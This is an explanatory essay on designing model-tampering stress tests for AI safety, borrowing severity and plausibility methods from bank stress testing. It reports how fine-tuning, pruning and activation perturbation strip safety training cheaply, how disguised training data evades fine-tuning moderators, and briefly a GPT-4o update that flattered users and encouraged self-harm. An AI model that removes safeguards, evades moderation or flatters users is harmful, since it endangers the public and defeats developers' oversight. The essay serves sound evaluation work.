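# Choosing severe but plausible tampering scenarios for model safety stress tests

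## What model tampering is and what a stress test of safety asks

Model tampering means changing the numbers inside an AI model, rather than the text given to it. Developers train their models to behave safely, for instance by refusing to help with a weapon, and tampering can undo that training while leaving the model about as capable as before. Evaluators check for this weakness by tampering with the model themselves and measuring how much of the safe behaviour survives. They must first decide on the attack budget, which is how much data, computing power, skill, time and access the simulated attacker has. The size of this budget largely determines the test's result.

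In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) added a defence to Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, and then attacked it. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.07 after a deliberately weak attack and at least 0.82 after a strong one, so an evaluator who ran only the weak attack would have passed it.

An attacker can make an attack stronger just by running it for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six published defences to four models, then trained each model on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers. Training ran for up to 3,375 steps, and they measured harmfulness at 21 points along the way. All 72 defended runs ended more harmful than they began. On Llama-3.1-8B, at the highest of three learning rates, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for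 the same model with no defence. One defence kept Zephyr below 0.07 throughout, though the model lost some capability, and nobody knows whether the defence would have held beyond the three passes over the data that were tested. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that withstanding an attack at one training budget is no evidence of withstanding it at a larger one, and that the attacker chooses the budget after release, when the defence is already fixed.

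Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that attackers can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training on enough data. A stress test that always simulates the strongest possible attack, with no limit on training or data, therefore gives the same result for every model. An evaluator can't tell from it which of two models is harder to break, or whether breaking either would be worth the effort.

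### What tampering changes

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. The weights are the strengths of those connections, and a typical model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network predicts text well, and after that they stay fixed. When someone types a prompt, the model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. These intermediate results are the activations, or latents, and they differ from prompt to prompt. A change to the weights lasts, but a change to the activations works only while someone keeps applying it.

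Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, which changes its weights. Developers use it to install much of a model's safety behaviour. In refusal training, they fine-tune the model to decline harmful requests. In unlearning, they fine-tune it to remove a particular body of knowledge, such as biology relevant to weapons, in the hope that the model will have no useful help to give even if it complies with a harmful request.

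Neither changes the model very deeply. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that unlearning has tended to obscure hazardous knowledge without removing it. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques meant to make models resist misuse. Keeping the hazardous text out of the original training data works better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which such filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as methods applied after training did.

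Unlike tampering, the better-known jailbreak leaves the model unchanged. It is an input-space attack, in which the attacker words a prompt to get past the model's safeguards. Evaluators cannot test every possible prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) than particles in the known universe. The worst answer that testers find by prompting is therefore only a lower bound on how bad the model's answers could be, and an attacker who holds the weights is not limited to prompts.

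Their definition of tampering, which Hossain and colleagues adopted, covers changes to both weights and activations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead uses the word to mean secret interference with a system during its development.

The main kinds are these:

- **Harmful fine-tuning** continues the model's training on examples of compliance with harmful requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in this way for less than $200 of computing.
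- **Harmless fine-tuning** adapts a model to some innocent purpose and erodes its safeguards by accident. Training on grade-school mathematics was enough to weaken one Llama 2 model, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), and in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87%.
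- **Pruning** deletes some of the weights, usually to make the model smaller and cheaper to run, and can take part of the safety behaviour with them.
- **Latent-space perturbation** adds a change to the model's embeddings or activations while it runs and leaves the weights alone.

Casper and colleagues list several more forms of tampering, including merging two models, storing the weights at lower precision, and planting hidden triggers. They add that research on tamper resistance has mostly tested fine-tuning, so evaluators know much less about how well defences work against the other forms.

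### Who is in a position to tamper

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the necessary computing power can carry out any kind of tampering. Users can also switch off any filters that came with the model, and the developer cannot take the release back. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company reverted to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

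Not everyone who can download a model can alter it. Tse and colleagues sort people into four tiers: ordinary users, who change no weights and rely on ready-made bypass tools; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams that can fine-tune the whole model; and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. Serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes computing and expertise that the lower tiers lack. But one capable team can strip out the safeguards and post the altered model for ordinary users to download.

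Some developers keep the weights on their own servers but sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads training data, the provider runs the training, and the customer uses the altered model without access to its weights. Customers therefore can't prune the model or perturb its activations, and the provider can inspect the data, monitor how the model is used and close accounts. Researchers have still removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 adversarial examples, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* recounts, and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes attacks that disguise the training data so that each example looks harmless to a moderator. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues from such results that the risk extends to any model outsiders can pay to fine-tune, which it takes to include most commercial models. That argument is reasonable, but removing safeguards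 is far cheaper when the weights are public, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes, and nobody can reverse it.

If the public can only prompt a model, outsiders cannot tamper with it unless they first get the weights through theft, a leak or an insider. Tampering is then no harder than with an open model, so nearly all the difficulty is in getting the weights. An evaluator therefore has to assess the company's security and staff before the number of fine-tuning steps matters.

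A model can also move from one of these situations to another. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote Tse and colleagues' framework, first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3, then opened wider access through its own servers, and finally published the weights. A model can't move in the other direction, so a developer who plans to publish the weights eventually has reason to test from the start against an attacker with full access.

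### Direct tests and proxy tests

Che and colleagues want to know how vulnerable models are to tampering, which matters if a model is open, offered for fine-tuning or liable to leak. They also want to know whether evaluators can learn something from tampering about prompts that nobody has thought of yet. That matters for every model, including those that outsiders can only prompt, even if theft is not a concern.

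In a direct test, the evaluator simulates an attack that somebody could actually carry out on the model. In a proxy test, the evaluator uses an attack that nobody expects in deployment because it may reveal something about attacks that people do expect. Che and colleagues justify proxy tests with the safety engineering rule that critical systems should be tested under stresses at least as extreme as those they will meet. For example, engineers design buildings to carry several times their intended load without expecting them to bear that much.

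The analogy with loading a floor is limited. Load is a single quantity, so a floor that bears five tonnes will also bear one. Perturbing a model's activations and jailbreaking it act on different parts of the system, so a model that withstands one may not withstand the other. Researchers have to show by experiment that the results correlate, as Che and colleagues did for some kinds of tampering on variants of a single model.

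"Plausible" therefore means something different for each kind of test. In a direct test, an attack is plausible if somebody with the assumed access, money and aim would attempt it. In a proxy test, the inference from the test attack to the attacks that worry people has to be plausible. The test attack itself can be far-fetched, provided that success with it goes along with success in those other attacks. A critic can therefore object to a direct test because nobody could carry out the attack, but a critic of a proxy test has to show that it fails to predict anything.

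What a tampering result shows depends on the access outsiders have to the model. If an evaluator perturbs the activations of an open-weight model and it starts to comply with harmful requests, anyone with the skill can download the model and do the same, so the finding needs no further support. If outsiders can only prompt the model, the same result gives the developer reason to search harder for a prompt that breaks it, but doesn't establish that one exists. The strength of that reason depends on the evidence that vulnerability to perturbation is linked to vulnerability to prompts.

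Direct tests of tampering are uncommon even for open-weight models, where the case for them is clearest. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported tests with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Yet Tse and colleagues consider such tests necessary before weights are released, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that a worst-case assessment of an open model requires malicious fine-tuning. It adds that it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously under realistic tampering.

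### Stress tests, benchmarks and red-teaming

A stress test puts a system through a specified adverse scenario and records how it performs. Bank supervisors run such tests on the institutions they oversee and ask for scenarios that are "severe but plausible". In a forward stress test, the evaluator chooses the scenario and observes the outcome. In a reverse stress test, the evaluator chooses a bad outcome and searches for the scenarios that would cause it; *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) phrases this as "what scenario breaks us". Applied to tampering, a forward test might train a model on 9,000 harmful examples and measure how often it still refuses. A reverse test would start with a score at which the refusals count as broken and look for the break point, the smallest attack budget that reaches that score.

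Unlike a stress test, a benchmark doesn't have to involve a shock. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a benchmark as a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. Evaluators use benchmarks within a stress test to score the model before and after the attack, and they need one for capability as well as one for harm. In one run by Zloczower and colleagues, harmfulness rose to a peak of 0.363, but capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255 by the end, leaving a model of little use to an attacker. Many evaluators therefore impose a utility constraint, which counts an attack only if the tampered model stays capable.

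In open-ended red-teaming, a dedicated team looks for weaknesses by any means it can think of. This is a good way to find failures that nobody had listed, but a result of no failures is hard to interpret, because the model may be sound or the team may have run short of time or ideas. A stress test specifies the attack beforehand, so outsiders can see what a pass covers and try variations. For example, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported that TAR, a defence for open-weight models, withstood a wide range of simulated attackers, including 26 in the biosecurity tests, with 500 fine-tuning steps as the default. According to Zloczower and colleagues, other researchers then repeated the attacks with a different random seed, training schedule or dataset and overturned conclusions drawn from the original tests, so a scenario evidently has to specify more than the number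 of steps.

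## What "severe but plausible" means in bank stress tests

Stress tests became a central part of bank supervision after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Supervisors have to decide each year how bad an imaginary recession should be, and they have sometimes got it badly wrong. Economists have defined both "severe" and "plausible" exactly, and their definitions are a useful starting point for choosing tampering scenarios, even where they don't carry over.

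### How a supervisory test runs

A bank pays for its lending partly with borrowed money, mostly deposits, and partly with capital, which belongs to its shareholders. Losses come out of the capital first. A bank with no capital left can't repay everyone it owes, so supervisors want to know how much capital would remain after a few very bad years.

A bank stress test starts with a scenario, which sets a value for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables in each quarter of an imagined recession. Models then estimate the quantities listed in the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications*: a bank's losses, revenues and expenses over the period, and the capital that results. The test compares that capital with a minimum called the hurdle rate. Suppose a bank starts with $12 of capital for every $100 of risk-adjusted assets. If it loses $8 on bad loans and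 earns $3 after expenses, it ends with $7, and it passes if the hurdle is $4.50.

In its latest annual test, the Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 banks against a severe global recession in which US unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points, to a peak of 10%. House prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Banks with large trading operations also face a sudden market price shock and the default of their largest counterparty, as FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* explains. The country's biggest banks had enough capital to withstand the scenario, according to Law360's *Big Banks Clear Fed Stress Tests Amid Capital Rule Overhaul*.

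A pass can be misleading if the scenario is too mild, the loss models underestimate the damage, or the test leaves out the business that later ruins the bank. Underestimated damage is easier to avoid in tampering tests, because evaluators can attack the actual AI model and measure the result, whereas bank supervisors have to estimate losses from a hypothetical recession.

### What the Basel Committee asks for

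The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on common guidelines, sets the international standard. Under Principle 4 of its *Stress testing* (2026), scenarios should be "sufficiently severe but plausible" and varied enough to test a bank's resilience meaningfully. The committee sets no numerical threshold for severity or plausibility, and says the right severity depends on the purpose of the exercise.

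Its guidance is mostly about how to choose a scenario. Designers should first identify the risks that matter to the bank, explain in a narrative how the scenario captures them, and document their reasons for leaving any out. The scenario's variables should be consistent with each other. For internal tests, banks should write their own scenarios aimed at their own weak points rather than just reuse the supervisor's. All designers should be ready to go beyond history if new weaknesses have appeared or if the historical data don't contain a severe crisis.

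The Basel Committee had good reason to warn against relying on history. Its *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) reports what the committee found when it reviewed banks' own stress tests during the financial crisis. Before the crisis, the scenarios that banks called severe typically produced losses no larger than a quarter's earnings, and usually much smaller. The shocks were mild and short. Banks also assumed that trouble in one market would not spread to others, but falling mortgage prices made lenders doubt each other and cut off the short-term funding that all of them needed.

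Part of the explanation is that banks had fitted their models to a long period of stability. The data from those years contained no sign that such losses were possible, and the correlations estimated from them no longer held once the crisis started. Some risk managers did propose harsher scenarios, but at many banks they struggled to get senior management to accept them. Boards and managers often dismissed extreme or innovative scenarios as implausible.

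### Past crises and expert judgement

In a 2016 Basel Committee survey of 54 banks, the most common sources of scenarios were historical experience and expert judgement, ahead of supervisors' scenarios and statistical methods (Basel Committee, *Supervisory and bank stress testing*, 2017).

Nobody can call a scenario impossible if it comes from a past crisis. But the next crisis may be worse, or may come from kinds of loans that didn't exist during the last one.

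Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which back much of the American mortgage market, passed a test of this kind until shortly before they collapsed. In 1992, Congress required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, to check whether each company had enough capital to survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses and large swings in interest rates. The regulator took its loss rates from the worst regional losses in its data, which were on loans made in 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma. It applied the test from 2002, and in the first half of 2008 it still reported that both companies held more capital than required. The government took control of them in September 2008, and the Treasury eventually put in about $187 billion.

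Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, blame both the scenario and the model. House prices in the scenario did not fall far enough. The regulator also never updated the model's equations or parameters while the rule was in force, even though mortgage lending changed a great deal, and the model predicted far too few losses. The test did include the mortgage losses that ruined the two companies, so coverage was not the main problem. A steeper fall in house prices would have helped, but a model that underestimates defaults will predict modest losses even in a harsh scenario.

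Experts can imagine a crisis that has never happened, so their judgement can make up for the limits of the historical record. But the scenario depends on which experts the bank asks. The Basel Committee found in 2009 that retail lenders at some banks had already been cutting back on subprime mortgages while traders at the same banks stayed optimistic about securities backed by those mortgages. Few banks had brought the two groups together to write a scenario.

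### The Federal Reserve's rule for unemployment

A fixed rule reduces this discretion. The Federal Reserve's *Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* measures severity mainly by the unemployment rate. The scenario raises unemployment by 3 to 5 percentage points from its current level or, if that would leave it below 10%, in most cases to at least 10%. For comparison, unemployment rose by about 4 points in the severe American recessions since the Second World War and by about 1 point in the mild ones.

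The 10% floor determined how far unemployment rose in the 2026 scenario. Unemployment started at about 4.5%, and even a rise of 5 points would have left it below 10%, so the Federal Reserve used a rise of nearly 5.5. If unemployment had started at 3.5%, it would have had to rise by 6.5 points, and if it had started at 8%, a rise of 3 points would have been enough. The shock is therefore largest when the economy is healthiest. This is deliberate, because a test that became harsher during a recession would push banks to lend less just when borrowers needed them. Similarly, share prices in the scenario fall by 50% plus half of their gain over the past year, with the added fall capped at 10 points, so a 12% gain leads to a 56% fall.

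The Federal Reserve also considered defining severity by probability, for example by choosing a recession with a 1% chance. It decided against this partly because the answer would depend on the forecasting model, and partly because people judge a recession by how high unemployment goes rather than by its place in a distribution. A rule about unemployment also guarantees that the scenario contains a recession of a known size. The Fed finished revising its stress tests on 30 September 2026, in a package that its board passed by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

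A rule like this fixes the direction of the shock as well as its size. In the Federal Reserve's recession scenario, interest rates on safe government bonds fall, with the five-year rate normally dropping by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Supervisors therefore learn little about a bank whose main danger is a rise in rates, which helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The Federal Reserve accepts that no single scenario can cover everything, but argues that a sufficiently severe one should leave banks with enough capital for other shocks that cause similar losses. That is reasonable for capital, because a dollar of it absorbs a dollar of loss from any source, but resistance to one kind of tampering can't substitute for resistance to another.

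Even so, about four in ten of the authorities the Basel Committee surveyed used only one adverse scenario. Three in ten used two, and the rest used more.

### How severe the European scenarios have been

Europe runs its main bank stress test every two or three years. Economists at the European Central Bank have tried to measure whether the scenarios are getting harsher. In *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios*, Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues (2025) first compared the scenarios with past downturns, using an index on which 0 is the average mild downturn and 100 is the worst on record. The 2023 and 2025 scenarios ranked as the most severe.

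They then measured how far each scenario lies from the official forecast. They fitted a statistical model to eight variables for each euro-area country, including growth, unemployment, house prices and interest rates. In this model random shocks drive the economy, and the economists calculated how far they would have to shift the distribution of those shocks to turn the forecast into the adverse scenario. They express the shift as a number between 0.5 and 1, which they compare to the bias of a coin. A value of 0.5 means no shift and corresponds to a fair coin, and a value near 1 corresponds to a coin that almost always lands on the same side.

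The 2020 scenario scored 0.81, the 2021 scenario slightly higher, the 2023 scenario about 0.93, and the 2025 scenario about 0.90. Figueres and colleagues treat 0.8 as a sensible lower bound for a severe but plausible scenario. They point out that the economists who invented the measure called a scenario scoring 0.83 unlikely but not completely implausible.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the measure depends on the sum of the squared shocks, so a long run of moderate shocks can rate as equally implausible as one extreme shock. In a model with eight variables and twelve periods, according to Figueres and colleagues, a single shock of ten standard deviations would give a score of 0.9, and nobody would call that plausible. But such a model has 96 shocks, and shifting every one of them by about one standard deviation (10 divided by the square root of 96) gives the same score.

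The ranking also depends on the initial state of the economy. Shocks do more damage when households and firms are deep in debt, so it takes larger shocks to produce the same recession when debts are low. Systemic risk was lower at the start of 2025 than in 2023 or 2021. Once Figueres and colleagues took this into account, the 2025 scenario became the most severe of the three.

A more basic limitation of the coin measure is that it puts severity and plausibility on a single scale. A high score means that the scenario is hard to reach from the forecast, which Figueres and colleagues read as both low plausibility and high severity. "Severe but plausible" then becomes a range of scores, and they propose no upper limit for it. The measure also deliberately leaves out the banks. Banks with little exposure to a risk may be unharmed by a very severe scenario, and some shocks that hurt the economy,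 such as higher interest rates, can raise banks' income.

*A severity function approach to scenario selection* (Mokinski, 2017) uses "severe" differently, to mean that a scenario puts the banking sector under serious stress. A plausible scenario is one with more than a negligible probability. Severity and plausibility are separate quantities here, so a severe scenario need not be improbable. This sense of "severe" is also more useful for tampering. A count of fine-tuning steps, like the depth of a recession, describes the shock, and an evaluator still has to find out how much harm it does.

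### Searching for the worst plausible loss

If severity and plausibility are separate, an evaluator can fix one and search over the other. In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) fix plausibility. They start from risk factors, such as economic output (GDP), interest rates and exchange rates, whose future values determine what a set of loans will earn. From past data they estimate the average change in each factor, how much it varies, and how the factors move together. A scenario is a list *r* with one value for each factor.

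They measure how far-fetched a scenario is by its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

Maha(*r*) = √[(*r* − μ)ᵀ Cov⁻¹ (*r* − μ)]

Here μ is the list of average values and Cov is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the factors vary and how they move together. With one factor, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. With two unrelated factors, the distances combine as in Pythagoras's theorem, so moves of 3 and 4 standard deviations give a distance of 5.

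Correlation strongly affects the distance. Suppose unemployment rates in two neighbouring countries have a correlation of 0.8. If both rise by 2 standard deviations, the distance is only 2.1, since the two usually rise together. If one rises by 2 standard deviations and the other falls by 2, the individual moves are the same size, but the distance is 6.3 because the rates rarely move so far in opposite directions.

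The evaluator next chooses a limit, *k*, and counts every scenario within that distance as plausible. A computer then searches the whole region for the scenario with the lowest expected profit, so nobody has to think of the worst scenario in advance. Raising *k* adds harsher, less plausible scenarios, which lets the evaluator see exactly how much plausibility is lost with each increase in severity.

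Sometimes an evaluator wants to fix only one factor, such as a fall in GDP, and must choose values for the others. Breuer and colleagues prove that the most plausible choice is to set each of them to its expected value given the fall in GDP. Leaving interest rates at their last observed level, for example, generally makes the scenario less plausible.

They tried the method on sets of 100 loans worth 1 million euros in total. In some sets the borrowers owed euros, and in others they owed Swiss francs but earned euros. The hand-picked scenario was a 3% fall in GDP, at a distance of 5.42. The table compares it with the worst scenario at the same distance, with all amounts in euros.

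| Loans | Expected profit without a shock | GDP falls by 3% | Worst case at the same distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francs, weaker borrowers | 16,001 | 15,950 | −98,101 |
| Francs, stronger borrowers | 15,999 | 15,870 | −95,591 |
| Euros, weaker borrowers | 16,000 | 14,249 | 13,291 |
| Euros, stronger borrowers | 16,000 | 15,811 | 15,626 |

The fall in GDP was a reasonable guess for the euro loans, where the search found a scenario only slightly worse, but it was useless for the franc loans. A bank that tested the franc loans against a deep recession would have expected to lose almost none of its profit, while an equally plausible scenario would have cost it about 11% of the loans' value, more than the 8% that regulators required it to hold as capital.

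The danger was that the franc would rise, because borrowers who earned euros would then owe more, and if it rose far enough many would default. A search limited to small shocks would instead have identified a fall in the franc as the worst case. The expected rate was about 1.53 francs to the euro. Within a distance of 2, the worst case for the weaker borrowers was a fall in the franc to 1.65, because the bank collects its interest margin in francs and the margin was then worth less in euros. The effect was slight, and expected profit was still 15,400. Within a distance of 4, the worst case was a rise in the franc to 1.31, with a loss of 26,084. For the stronger borrowers, a fall was still the worst case at a distance of 4, and a rise became the worst case only at 6, with a loss of 135,203.

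So scaling up the most damaging small shock doesn't always produce the most damaging large shock. An evaluator who looks for a model's weak point with a small attack budget and then scales up the most damaging attack is assuming that it will still be the most damaging at the larger budget.

Testing the factors one at a time would also have missed much of the loss. Breuer and colleagues found that, at a distance of 4, the exchange rate alone accounted for 65.3% of the worst-case loss on loans to the weaker franc borrowers, while GDP and interest rates alone accounted for almost none. The remaining 35% or so arose only when the factors moved together.

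All of these distances depend on past data. If yearly changes in GDP followed a normal distribution, a fall of 5.42 standard deviations would happen about once in 34 million years. The euro area's economy shrank by more than 4% in 2009, the year the paper came out. The euro then fell below 1.10 francs in August 2011, further than in any of the worst cases, though over two years rather than one. The search identified the right danger, but estimates based on past data greatly understated its likelihood.

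Mokinski instead fixes the severity, for instance by requiring that 99% of possible scenarios be milder, and looks for the most probable scenario that severe. For German banks, this produced a two-year recession with little difference between short-term and long-term interest rates, which reduces what banks earn from lending. When losses are proportional to the shocks and the shocks follow a normal distribution, his method and that of Breuer and colleagues give the same scenario. In practice, the choice between them depends on whether people find it easier to agree on how improbable a scenario may be or how severe it must be. Like Mokinski's method, reverse stress testing starts from the damage.

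### Why the number of risk factors matters

Earlier researchers had defined the plausible region by probability rather than distance. They took the region around the average that contains, say, 95% of all scenarios and looked for the worst loss inside it. Two people can apply this method to the same investments and get different answers. Breuer and colleagues give the example of a bond portfolio that depends on interest rates in ten foreign currencies. One risk manager describes each yield curve (the interest rates for loans of different lengths) by 7 points, which makes 150 risk factors in all. Another uses 15 points, which makes 310. The second manager calculates a maximum loss 1.4 times as high for the same bonds.

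The 1.4 follows from how distance behaves when there are many factors. Assume that the factors follow a normal distribution. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a random scenario is then the sum of *n* independent squared standard normal variables, where *n* is the number of factors. Such a sum has a chi-square distribution with *n* degrees of freedom, and its average is *n*. Every added factor therefore pushes the typical scenario further from the centre, and the region has to grow to keep 95% of scenarios inside. Its radius is the square root of the 95% quantile:

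- for 1 factor, √3.84 = 1.96
- for 150 factors, √179.6 ≈ 13.4
- for 310 factors, √352.1 ≈ 18.8

If the value of the bonds moves in proportion to the factors, the worst loss within a radius is the radius multiplied by the standard deviation of the portfolio's value. Both managers hold the same bonds, so that standard deviation is practically the same for both. The ratio of their maximum losses is therefore about the ratio of their radii, 18.8 / 13.4 = 1.40.

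Fixing the radius removes the disagreement. At *k* = 3, both managers find a maximum loss of three standard deviations, and adding factors that don't affect the portfolio doesn't change it. In this simple case, the chance of losing more than the maximum within radius *k* is the chance that a normal variable falls more than *k* standard deviations below its average, however many factors there are. That chance is 1% for *k* = 2.33 and less than one in 10⁴⁰ for the first manager's radius of 13.4, so the 95% region, which seemed moderate, was implausibly severe.

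With a fixed radius, the region no longer contains most of what might happen. With 150 factors, an ordinary scenario lies about 12 units from the centre, far outside a radius of 5.42. "Plausible" then describes the size of the loss and no longer the share of scenarios inside the region. Anyone who limits the size of a latent-space perturbation faces the same problem, since a language model's activations are lists of thousands of numbers.

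### When a scenario is too extreme to act on

If supervisors made every scenario catastrophic to avoid false reassurance, managers would face, as Breuer and colleagues put it, an embarrassing decision about whether to respond to an alarming result from a scenario they don't believe in. No bank would change its lending because a test showed it would fail if unemployment reached 60%. Every other bank would fail too, just as every model fails against an attacker with no limits. Managers who get used to ignoring such results may also ignore one that matters.

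This is a good argument against extreme scenarios, but people have misused it. The boards that rejected harsher scenarios before 2008 gave the same reason, and events soon turned out worse than the scenarios they had rejected. The people who find a scenario implausible are often those who would have to pay for the remedy, so their disbelief is weak evidence. Setting the limit before anyone sees the results, with a rule like the Federal Reserve's or a chosen distance, makes it harder to dismiss a scenario just because the bank did badly.

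A test can also lose credibility by being too easy. The Federal Reserve lists credibility among its principles for designing scenarios, by which it means that the public and the markets should believe the test is severe enough. It therefore allows variables to go beyond anything in the historical record.

Managers are more likely to act on a harsh result if it has a specific cause. In the worst case for the franc loans, that cause was the exchange rate. Currency options could remove nearly all of the exchange rate's effect on the expected loss, at least while interest rates and the rest of the economy stayed as assumed. Managers might well doubt that the franc would ever rise that far and still decide to insure against it.

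## What makes a tampering attack plausible

Economists judge the plausibility of a recession by comparing it with past ones. Evaluators have no comparable record for tampering, and even a long record could mislead them, because attackers choose what to do. The main alternative is to judge an attack by what it costs the attacker and what it yields. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Nobody aims a recession at a particular bank's weak spot, whereas attackers look for a model's weak spot and aim at it.
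2. The frequency of past attacks therefore sets no upper limit on future ones.
3. The plausibility of an attack should therefore depend on its cost and its yield.

The argument applies to direct tests but not to proxy tests, which may use attacks that nobody would pay for.

### How attackers differ from recessions

One bank's excessive lending against houses doesn't make house prices fall further, whereas an attacker looks for the weaknesses of a particular model. Depositors are more like attackers, because they look for weakness and withdraw their money first from the bank they trust least.

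An evaluator can use how customers actually fine-tune to estimate how likely harmless fine-tuning is to erode safeguards, because such fine-tuning isn't aimed at a weak spot. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, makes a similar distinction between accidents and attacks for AI agents, which are models that take actions such as making payments. In its analysis, a faulty update that reaches many agents at once behaves like an ordinary economic shock, but a deliberate attack doesn't, because the attacker studies the defences before choosing it.

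Past frequencies are a poor guide to which attacks are plausible, because a record of attacks on undefended models can't include the attacks that people will design to beat a new defence. Nagaraj and Lee add that attackers' incentives bias the record. Most attackers want money and avoid targets that would bring a determined police response, so most recorded attacks are modest. More years of data on the same people wouldn't show what a rarer attacker who wants to cause as much damage as possible would do.

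Investigators also see only some of the attacks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It selected accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques, so the sample isn't representative even of its own bans. Data on banned accounts also leaves out people who alter open-weight models on private machines, because they don't need an account to do so.

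Past attacks are useful as a lower limit on how severe a plausible attack can be. If people have already removed a model's safeguards for less than $200, an evaluator can't call a $200 attack on a similar model implausible.

The final step of the argument is weaker, because cost isn't necessarily a good guide even if frequencies are no guide. Evaluators could instead ask intelligence analysts what attackers intend, but intentions are hard to observe and can change suddenly. Cost is more stable, because an attacker who switches methods still has to pay for the new one. Evaluators can also measure part of the cost by carrying out the attack themselves.

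Yield is harder to measure, and it depends on the attacker's alternatives. If removing a model's safeguards costs $500 but an equally capable model without safeguards is free to download, the attack is cheap but almost pointless. An evaluator therefore needs to ask how much more a criminal could do with the tampered model than with whatever else is available.

### What attackers are doing with open models

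On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers use hacking software built for security testing and run it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the program attracting the most attention. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that good security practice would have stopped nearly everything it had seen.

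The NCSC had earlier judged it almost certain that most cyber threat groups would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. The models have also improved. In an independent evaluation described by Lawfare, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured hacking tasks with closed models released about two months earlier, but it was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets now sell jailbroken and custom models.

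This evidence shows that attackers want open models and can run them. It is much weaker evidence about tampering, since Martin doesn't report whether the attackers had altered any weights. They may not have needed to, if the models would already help with hacking when someone presented the task as a security test. The NCSC's findings suggest that most attackers try easy, familiar methods before inventing new ones, so a set of plausible scenarios should include standard attacks as well as ingenious ones.

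### Replacing improbability with cost

Nagaraj and Lee turn the argument about cost into a formula. They start from a standard way of measuring financial risk, which takes the worst case over many scenarios but subtracts a penalty from each:

worst case = max over *Q* of { E_*Q*[harm] − α(*Q*) }

Here *Q* is a scenario, E_*Q*[harm] is the expected harm if it happens, and α(*Q*) is the penalty. In finance, the penalty measures how improbable the scenario is. Breuer and colleagues' limit on Mahalanobis distance works like a penalty that is zero for scenarios within the limit and infinite for those outside it.

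For a deliberate attack, Nagaraj and Lee set α(*Q*) equal to the attacker's cost, including effort, sophistication and the risk of detection. An attacker who maximises harm minus cost will then choose the same scenario that the formula selects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator can put a dollar value on the harm from three attacks:

| Attack | Harm | Cost | Harm minus cost | Harm per dollar |
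|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief fine-tuning | $2,000 | $100 | $1,900 | 20 |
| Longer fine-tuning | $60,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 | 12 |
| Extensive retraining | $500,000 | $2,000,000 | −$1,500,000 | 0.25 |

Extensive retraining does the most harm, but it costs more than it achieves. Under the formula, the longer fine-tuning run is therefore the binding scenario, the one used to judge whether the defence is good enough. The binding scenario is the most cost-effective attack, which need not be the most extreme.

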